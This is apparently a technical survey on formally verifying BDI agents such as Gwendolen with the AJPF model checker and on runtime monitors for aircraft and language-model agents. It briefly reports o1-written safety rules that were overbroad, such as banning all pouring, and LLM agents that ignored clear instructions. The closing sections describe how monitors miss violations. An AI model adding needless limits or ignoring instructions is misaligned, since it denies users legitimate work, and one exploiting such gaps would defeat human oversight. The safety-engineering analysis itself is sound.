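In Gwendolen, an intention is a stack of steps stored with the events that caused them. Suppose an engine fails at 120 knots and the agent has just added the belief `engine_failed`, which creates an event. The next cycle has six stages, as Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, defines them:

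1. **Select an intention.** By default, the agent takes the newest one that is not waiting for something, here the engine-failure event.
2. **Find plans.** Both plans have the right trigger, but only the abandon plan's guard holds.
3. **Apply a plan.** By default, the agent uses the first applicable plan in the programmer's order and puts its body on the intention.
4. **Carry out one step.** The copilot calls "abandon".
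5. **Perceive.** The agent reads its sensors and messages, and creates an intention to add or remove each belief that has changed.
6. **Handle messages.** Each new message becomes an event.

A Soar rule can match for as long as a situation lasts, whereas these Gwendolen plans respond only when the agent gains a belief. If the engine fails at 138 knots, the copilot calls "abandon" once. No plan has `+past_v1` as its trigger, so Gwendolen discards that event when the speed passes V1. Unlike the original copilot, this one does not call "continue" after "abandon" on this run.

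Conflicting rules can still cause problems in Gwendolen. Suppose the designer adds a plan that calls "continue" when a tyre bursts at 100 knots or more. If an engine fails and a tyre bursts at 120 knots, each event triggers its own plan, so the pilot hears both calls. Soar made no call in the same situation. Hearing both calls is no safer than hearing none, but Gwendolen's semantics defines this outcome, and a model checker can find it.

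### Running the agent program in a model checker

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) described a verification system for BDI programs built around a model checker called AJPF. AJPF extends Java Pathfinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine, returns to each point where the run could have gone differently, and tries the alternatives. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run the interpreter and the agent's plans together. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this approach because AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation.

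Engineers therefore don't need a translator like the one from Soar to Uppaal, and a bug in the interpreter affects the runs that AJPF checks. Checking these runs is useful because written semantics can contain mistakes. In Dennis's report, one rule puts an agent to sleep by setting the "sleep flag" to true, but the text accompanying another rule says that this setting keeps the agent awake.

To check the agent, engineers replace the sensors with a generator that supplies beliefs at random, and AJPF explores every choice the generator could make. The takeoff copilot receives three yes-or-no beliefs, so each reading has 2³ = 8 possible combinations and three readings have 8³ = 512 possible sequences. In some of these sequences, `engine_failed` appears below V1, disappears, and returns above V1. The copilot then calls "abandon" and later "continue", as it might in service if a sensor had a loose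 connection. The designer can prevent this by recording the first call as a belief and testing for that belief in both guards.

Dennis and colleagues (2018) found similar faults in an agent that controls satellites, after they had tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. The agent needed extra plans for a thruster that broke after it had aborted, and for one that broke again after a successful repair.

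The generator is a model, and it can leave out something important. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, wrote a Gwendolen agent with a single plan, which stops a nuclear-inspection robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. They used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. But the generator printed in the study supplies only the belief "stopped". With that generator the agent would never believe it was too close, so AJPF would prove the property even without the plan. The robot did stop in every laboratory test. AJPF also cannot express time limits, so "immediately" in the requirement became "eventually" in the formula.

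### What a proof about beliefs establishes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, propose proving that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, which is different from proving that nothing unsafe happens. One such property for the copilot is that if it believes the speed has passed V1, it never calls "abandon":

G(B past_v1 → ¬A abandon),

where ¬ means "not" and A marks an action. A proof covers every sequence of beliefs that the generator can supply. But if the airspeed sensor reads 135 knots when the aircraft is doing 150, the copilot does not believe it has passed V1. It calls "abandon", the aircraft runs off the runway, and the property still holds.

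Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit on two grounds. First, nobody can model the real world exactly, so any proof about real effects depends on assumptions that may be hidden in the model. Second, pilots are judged in a similar way, since certification in aviation is normally based on the assumption that a pilot with the right information will act safely. A proof about an agent's beliefs provides evidence for the corresponding assumption about the agent.

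The comparison with pilots is imperfect because a pilot may notice that an airspeed reading does not fit the engine noise or how fast the runway is passing. An agent will detect the mismatch only if someone has written a plan to check for it. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to show that a search robot on a grid of nine squares either sees a trapped person or eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot's sensors and movements are correct and that the person stays still. From the AJPF result and these assumptions, an automatic prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. Because the assumptions are listed, it is easy to see why the derivation fails if the person can move.

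The copilot's formula can also produce a false alarm. In AJPF's property language, A abandon stays true for as long as "abandon" is the last action that changed the surroundings. After a correct call at 138 knots, A abandon is still true when the speed passes V1, so the property fails even though the copilot has said nothing new. To avoid this, the designer can have the plan close the speech channel after the call and lock the plan so that the agent does nothing else between the two steps.

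The formula can also miss a fault. If the engine fails just as the speed reaches V1, one sensor reading can contain both facts. Gwendolen adds them to the agent's beliefs one at a time, so the agent may react to the engine failure before it adds `past_v1`. The call is then wrong, but the formula still holds because the agent did not yet have that belief. An engineer can detect this with a formula about the sensor facts, or use a variant of Gwendolen that updates the beliefs as soon as the agent perceives the facts.

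### Separating decisions from control

Dennis and colleagues leave continuous control, such as steering a satellite along a path, to conventional software. An "abstraction engine" connects this software to the agent by turning measurements into beliefs. A fuel pressure of 65.3, for example, might become "the thruster is working".

This keeps the search much smaller. A model of the copilot that stored the airspeed in whole knots from 0 to 180 would have 181 values for speed alone, while the Gwendolen copilot has only `past_v1`, which is either true or false. The usual alternative is a hybrid automaton, a state machine with equations of motion in each state. Checking one often means analysing the decisions and physics together, and existing tools scale badly when the decisions are complex.

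The separation also prevents AJPF from detecting some errors. If the abstraction engine mistakenly compares the speed with 160 knots instead of 140, every proof about `past_v1` still holds.

The study's cruise-control agent provides a more realistic example. AJPF proved that the car accelerates only if the agent believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. A separate calculation, from an earlier analysis by Loos and colleagues, determines what is safe. The following car must be able to stop in time even if it accelerates throughout the reaction time ε before braking:

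x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B.

Here x and v are position and speed, f and l mark the following and leading cars, and A is now the greatest acceleration. The following car brakes at b or harder, and the leading car brakes at B at most. Dennis and colleagues print this formula without the term εv_f, presumably a copying error. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = B = 6 and A = 2 metres per second squared, and ε = 0.5 seconds. The required gap is 20.3 metres with the term and 0.3 metres without it, yet the proof about the agent is equally valid with either formula.

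### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked an agent made up of 44 Gwendolen plans against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. They argued that an aircraft without a pilot should make the decisions the rules require of a pilot.

| Rule | Property that AJPF proved |
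|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | If the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is right |
| Aircraft near an aerodrome must turn left unless told otherwise | If the agent believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome, and does not believe anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe its direction is right |
| Aircraft must not taxi without permission | If the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

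Each check with AJPF took minutes or hours. Checking a simpler version of the agent, written for the model checker SPIN, took milliseconds. Webster and colleagues do not report how many states either tool searched. To test the method, they planted an error that made the aircraft turn right to avoid an object and then left to follow its route, and AJPF found it.

The first property is weaker than the rule. In the printed code, a single plan sets the direction to "right" and then adds the belief that an object is approaching. An agent that ignored every sensor warning would never add that belief, so it would satisfy the property. A stronger property would require a right turn after every warning.

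Webster and colleagues then let the agent turn left when the other aircraft seemed about to turn left. This breaks the literal rule, so they changed the property to allow the turn. The change is reasonable, since pilots are also expected to depart from a rule when following it would be dangerous. But the new property came from the team's judgement instead of the regulations, so pilots or regulators would need to validate it.

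### How far the search scales

For the satellite agent, Dennis and colleagues report both the number of states and the time on a 2.8 GHz laptop.

| Property, under stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position, with no failures | 33 | 10 s |
| It reaches its position even if one particular thruster breaks, provided the break is repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
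| It reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, when any of three can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader gets four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader gets them from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

AJPF processed about 3.5 states a second in the largest of these checks, compared with about 117 for Uppaal in the largest ACT-R test by Langenfeld and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the computers differed and the tools define states differently, but AJPF is clearly slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), on another agent language, makes the same criticism.

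This slowness limits what engineers can prove. Dennis and colleagues could not check the property about repairable breaks when all three thrusters could fail, because the search became too large. They checked the leader and the other satellites separately, treating messages as random inputs, which kept each search smaller. These checks do not cover corrupted messages or a malicious satellite.

One of the formulas is also weaker than intended. It is meant to show that the leader never assigns a satellite to two positions at once. As printed, it rules out only assigning a satellite to all three positions (left, middle and right), so an assignment to both left and middle would still satisfy it.

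### PLEXIL

NASA developed PLEXIL, another language with a formal semantics, for carrying out plans on spacecraft and robots. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, with conditions that determine when each node starts, ends or repeats. Some nodes send commands or change variables. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu defined the semantics in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the language is deterministic, meaning that the same plan always runs the same way if it receives the same information in the same order.

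This rules out the random choice Soar makes between equally acceptable operators, but it does not make a plan correct. A plan with one node for each takeoff rule could still call "abandon" at 138 knots and "continue" at 140, unless the designer let the second node start only if the first had not run.

### Choosing between Soar and Gwendolen

| | Soar | Gwendolen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options | Preferences and learned values | Order of the plans, by default |
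| When nothing applies | Opens a subgoal to work out what to do | Ignores a new belief, or marks a goal as a problem |
| Learning in service | Rules, values and memories | No new plans |
| Model checking | Faster tools, but only after translation | AJPF runs the program directly, but slowly |
| Existing Soar agent | Keeps its rules | Needs rewriting and validating again |

Gwendolen suits a copilot that follows written procedures. No rule in Dennis's semantics changes the agent's plans, so learning cannot invalidate a proof the way chunking can in Soar. Rewriting Soar rules as Gwendolen plans can introduce mistakes, but AJPF checks the same plans that the aircraft would run, so no error in a further translation could hide a fault in them.

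Soar is the better choice for an agent that must plan in unforeseen situations or adapt to its pilot. A large Soar agent may also have been tested for years, and engineers would have to repeat much of that testing after rewriting it in another language. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that Gwendolen has relatively few users, so a company may struggle to find experienced programmers.

Some projects could use Soar to plan the route and Gwendolen to make the few decisions that could cause an accident. Engineers would then have to prove that Soar could not act without going through the Gwendolen agent.

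### Agents that learn or use a language model

Dennis and colleagues deferred agents that learn new plans to future work. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, finds that planning is now the most explored use of machine learning in belief-desire-intention agents. Most proposals based on language models produce plans as ordinary text, which is hard to verify. Plans in a formal language could be verified, but getting a model to write valid ones reliably is an open problem.

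Engineers would still have to check each valid plan before use, probably on the ground, as with Soar's chunks. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded environments, but plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings are beyond existing approaches.

A language model could instead supply beliefs while the plans stay fixed. For example, it might process radio calls and output whether the controller has said that the runway is blocked. If the only possible outputs are "blocked" and "not blocked", AJPF can explore both at every step, as it does for a sensor. The proof then covers the copilot's decisions for either output, but engineers still need evidence of how often the model gets the controller's message wrong.

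## Monitoring the agent while it runs

Verifying a whole agent before it runs is slow, even in a language designed for verification, and the result can become outdated if the agent learns. Runtime assurance requires less verification because engineers check only a few properties of the unverified agent while it runs, and switch to a simpler, verified controller when one of those properties is about to fail.

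### Monitor, switch and fallback

Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describes the classic design, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller operates inside limits that a certified controller protects. It has three parts:

- The **monitor** compares the state of the aircraft, or an action the agent proposes, with the limits.
- The **switching rule** determines when control passes to the fallback and when it returns.
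- The **fallback** keeps the aircraft safe or brings it back to safety.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. It does not have to match the agent's abilities, so a fallback for the urban copilot could ignore the pilot's preferences and guide the aircraft to a landing site chosen before takeoff.

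The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The Japanese Standards Association still listed that edition in 2026. The standard adds an input manager to the three parts and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. The added parts must still meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, but a developer can upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval.

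The committee wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft, though it may apply to aspects of crewed ones. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the standard's second revision. One of them works for the FAA, but that does not mean the FAA has accepted the method for any particular aircraft.

### A margin for the takeoff monitor

Suppose the invented copilot keeps learning in service, and engineers place a monitor between it and the speech system. The monitor must reject "abandon" at or above 140 knots. Comparing the latest reading with 140 is not enough, because the reading may be slightly wrong and the aircraft keeps accelerating while the call goes out. The monitor should pass "abandon" only if

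v + e + a × d < 140,

where v is the airspeed reading, e is the largest sensor error, a is the greatest acceleration, and d is the time from the reading to the event that has to happen below V1.

In this example, e is 2 knots and a is 4 knots per second. A reading can be 0.2 seconds old, and the monitor and speech system need another 0.3 seconds. If only the call has to come before V1, d is 0.5 seconds and the margin is 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 knots, so the monitor rejects "abandon" at readings of 136 knots or more. But the regulatory definition of V1 refers to the pilot's first action. If the pilot needs 1.5 seconds to hear the call and act on it, d is 2 seconds, the margin is 10 knots and the limit falls to 130 knots.

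With the wider margin, neither call is certain to be safe between 130 and 140 knots, because continuing is certain to be safe only from V1 upwards. For those 2.5 seconds, the monitor can only keep the copilot silent and leave the decision to the pilot. Spare runway would help, because if the pilot could still stop from 150 knots, the monitor could pass "abandon" up to a reading of 140.

When the monitor blocks a wrong call, the pilot still needs the right one. If the over-general learned rule proposes *abandon takeoff* at 150 knots, for example, the pilot needs to hear "continue". The fallback could implement the two original rules in a few lines of fixed code, with "abandon" limited to readings below 130 knots. It would take over when the monitor rejects a call, or when the agent has made no call within half a second of an engine failure. The monitor would also have to store the first call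 so that it can block "continue" after "abandon".

In this small example, the fallback does the agent's whole job, so the designer could leave the agent out. Runtime assurance helps more when the agent does many useful tasks and only a few of them can cause an accident.

### Actions, rules and assumptions

A monitor can check what the agent does, which rules it holds, or whether the world still fits the assumptions behind an earlier proof.

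| What the monitor checks | Takeoff example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reject "abandon" at readings of 130 or more | A bad plan, until the agent tries to carry out a forbidden step |
| Rules | Reject a new rule that proposes *abandon takeoff* without testing the speed | Rules that are acceptable singly but conflict with one another |
| Assumptions | Report an acceleration above 4 knots a second, or a reading more than 0.2 seconds old | A wrong decision while every assumption holds |

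Monitoring the agent's actions requires no knowledge of Soar and works regardless of what the agent has learned. Monitoring its rules can catch a fault before the agent acts on it, but a thorough check needs a model of Soar's decision cycle, so the missing semantics are a problem here too.

In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) argued for monitoring the assumptions behind a safety case, because a failed assumption is a warning that the case's argument no longer applies. He expected monitoring software requirements to help little, because they are too local and a system can be in serious trouble without violating any of them.

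In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the data bus. Both had faults, and the system gave control to the one that could not send anything over the bus. The backups stayed off because they would start only if both computers failed. A check that the computer in charge could send commands would have exposed the fault.

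Rushby doubts the value of monitoring software against its requirements, partly because DO-178B already works well at preventing violations. An agent that writes its own rules has no such protection, so monitoring its actions is more useful than his argument suggests.

### Verifying under assumptions, then monitoring them

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use one set of assumptions twice. The engineer writes them in a small language with three kinds of statement:

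- *When* the agent has one belief, it also has, or lacks, another.
- One belief or action comes *before* another belief.
- An action *causes* a belief.

A compiler turns these statements into a formal description of the permitted sequences of events. One program generates from it the environment for AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, and another generates a monitor. During verification, AJPF explores only the permitted sequences. While the agent runs, the monitor reports any event that the description does not permit, because the proof may not apply from then on.

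The team tested this on a cruise-control agent and on an agent that drives NASA's Curiosity rover between four points, both in simulation.

| | Cruise control | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF without the assumptions | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | Ran out of memory |
| AJPF with the assumptions | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 10,438 states, 51 s |
| Monitor's average time per event | 0.5 ms | 0.68 ms |

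The time per event did not grow over runs of about 500 events, and the monitor hardly changed memory use. An aircraft accelerating at 4 knots a second gains less than 0.003 knots in 0.68 milliseconds, so a monitor this fast would add almost nothing to the takeoff margin.

In one version of the cruise control, the car never overrides its driver. AJPF could prove that the car eventually brakes in danger only by assuming that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. In the simulator, a driver could break this assumption and crash the car. The monitor logged the violation as the driver accelerated, but it had no fallback to trigger, so it could not prevent the crash.

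The rover's monitor was slower to react. The team had assumed that the command to open the camera mast always works, and they tested the monitor by making the mast fail to open. The assumption sets no time limit for the mast to open, so the monitor reported nothing until the rover's next action. In an aircraft, that action might be dangerous.

One of the cruise-control assumptions looks wrong. It requires the driver to accelerate before the car reaches the speed limit, but the agent is meant to reach that limit by itself. The smaller search therefore left out ordinary driving. The monitor would report the violated assumption on the first such trip, which is a good reason to have one, although Ferrando and colleagues do not discuss the case.

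### Does monitoring avoid the formal gap?

The argument for monitoring a Soar agent instead of proving it correct runs as follows:

1. Safety depends on what the agent does, whichever rules led to it.
2. A monitor can check every action before it takes effect.
3. The monitor, switch and fallback are small enough to verify.
4. Therefore the system can be safe without a formal semantics for Soar.

Monitoring works for the over-general learned rule, because the monitor can block the rule's call without any information about chunking. But the argument depends on conditions that its premises don't state.

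The monitor still needs a formal property, and people make the same mistakes writing one for a monitor as they do for a model checker. Some formulas that a model checker accepts are also useless in flight. "The copilot eventually makes a call" cannot fail while the flight continues, so the designer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline. With a monitor, though, reviewers examine a handful of properties instead of a whole rule base.

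If the monitor and the agent read the same faulty airspeed sensor, they will make the same mistake. Rushby also warns that instruments cannot readily detect every failed assumption, particularly assumptions about which faults can occur.

**Time to recover.** A monitor that waits for the aircraft to be in danger may act too late. Once the pilot has started braking at 150 knots, no later call can restore the lost runway. The limit therefore has to depend on what the fallback can still achieve. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define such a limit for aircraft. Let h(x) be zero or more when state x respects the safety limits, and let φ(t, x) be the state after t seconds of a backup manoeuvre that starts from x. State x is safe if

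h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T,

and if the manoeuvre has by time T reached a region in which it can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. V1 is a simple limit of this kind, because from any lower speed the pilot can still brake to a stop on the runway. The result is only as good as the model that predicts φ, and V1 for a dry runway is wrong on a wet one.

When a person has to carry out the recovery, the warning must come even earlier. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate alerts that give a test pilot time to abort a manoeuvre. Its guarantees are statistical because the purpose of test flights is to learn how the aircraft behaves.

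**A safe fallback may not exist.** Rushby considers a severely damaged aircraft, for which the certified controller may no longer work. The designer could remove the limits on the adaptive controller and let it try, but this would require a way to decide when to do so. Rushby thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and pilots would never use a manual one. He finds Simplex more attractive for routine improvements, such as trimming an aircraft more efficiently. Conventional controllers can need as many as 30 sets of parameters for different flight conditions, and crude ones that only have to be safe would need far fewer. The lack of a fallback is a problem for Soar because its reasoning is most useful in unforeseen situations, where a verified fallback is least likely to exist.

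**Switching.** Frequent changes of control are also a hazard. If the airspeed reading wavers between 129 and 131 knots, a rule that follows every reading will alternately pass and block "abandon". The fallback can avoid this by keeping control until the takeoff is over, but the agent can't help during that time. The FAA-sponsored study of adaptive systems suggested gradual transitions. Singletary and colleagues' system makes them by mixing the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre and increasing the backup's share as the aircraft approaches a limit. This works for a control stick, but not for a choice between "abandon" and "continue", which has no intermediate option.

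Rushby proposed generating the fallback controller automatically from a model. A program would treat control as a game against the environment and search for a strategy that stays safe whatever the environment does. Certifiers would examine the model and trust the program. This could prevent mistakes in writing the fallback, but the model would still need validation, and the program could not produce a controller if no safe strategy exists.

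### Flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their runtime assurance system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights in September 2024, the system kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude, position and combinations of these, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. This is strong evidence that runtime assurance can work on a fast aircraft with well-understood physics. However, the system was supervising a human pilot, so the tests do not show how it would handle an AI agent's commands.

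AI agents flew the same aircraft in April 2026. One used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target 27 times in eight flights (DefenseScoop, 2026). A parallel programme put another developer's agent on board and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The Air Force did not state how often those rules intervened or whether they ever failed. The 27 intercepts show that the first agent could fly the task, but they do not measure how well the safety rules worked. None of these accounts mentions a Soar or ACT-R agent.

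### Written rules for language-model agents

Researchers now use similar monitors on language-model agents, which are even harder to verify by proof. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that each have a trigger, a check and a response. One rule stops a household robot when it is about to pour liquid onto anything that should not get wet. These are condition-action rules, so a large set of them can contain the same kinds of conflicts and gaps as an agent's own rule base.

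With rules written by people, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. An autonomous driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios, and evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average. These results show that the enforcement works, but people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks the tests covered.

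Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Those rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad. A vague instruction about unsafe pouring led to a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. o1's collision rule stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the following distance.

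AgentSpec checks one proposed action at a time, so it can miss a violation that depends on earlier steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole record of a run. A language model translates written instructions into formal rules, and a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true at once, checks the agent's actions against those rules. The paper's main example is a rule that an agent must validate a measurement of a car's motion before using it to identify moving objects. If the agent skips the validation, each step it does take looks normal by itself.

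On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 of the violations and raised 12 false alarms. Li and colleagues built this test set around violations that span several steps. The two systems' results were much closer on two public benchmarks where a single action usually reveals the problem.

VIGIL's errors had two main causes. It missed violations when the relevant steps happened inside a script that the monitor could not observe, and it raised false alarms when the language model translated a rule badly. In one case, the model dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar. The solver applied the rule exactly as translated, so the monitor blocked a change to a single event.

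Checking time would also matter in an aircraft. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds, in which the example aircraft gains about 1 knot. The full process, including translation, took 4.38 seconds, in which the aircraft gains more than 17 knots. Engineers could translate the rules before the flight, which would also give a person time to review them.

Even a perfect translation carries over any mistakes in the original instructions. Li and colleagues examined 216 runs of tools from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks and confirmed violations in 34. Sometimes the agent ignored a clear instruction, but other violations came from faulty instructions. One NVIDIA workflow set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, and a Cloudflare example broke the company's own rule for handling secrets. For a copilot, pilots and safety engineers would have to write or approve the monitor's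 rules separately from whoever wrote the agent's, because someone who misunderstands V1 will make the same mistake in both.
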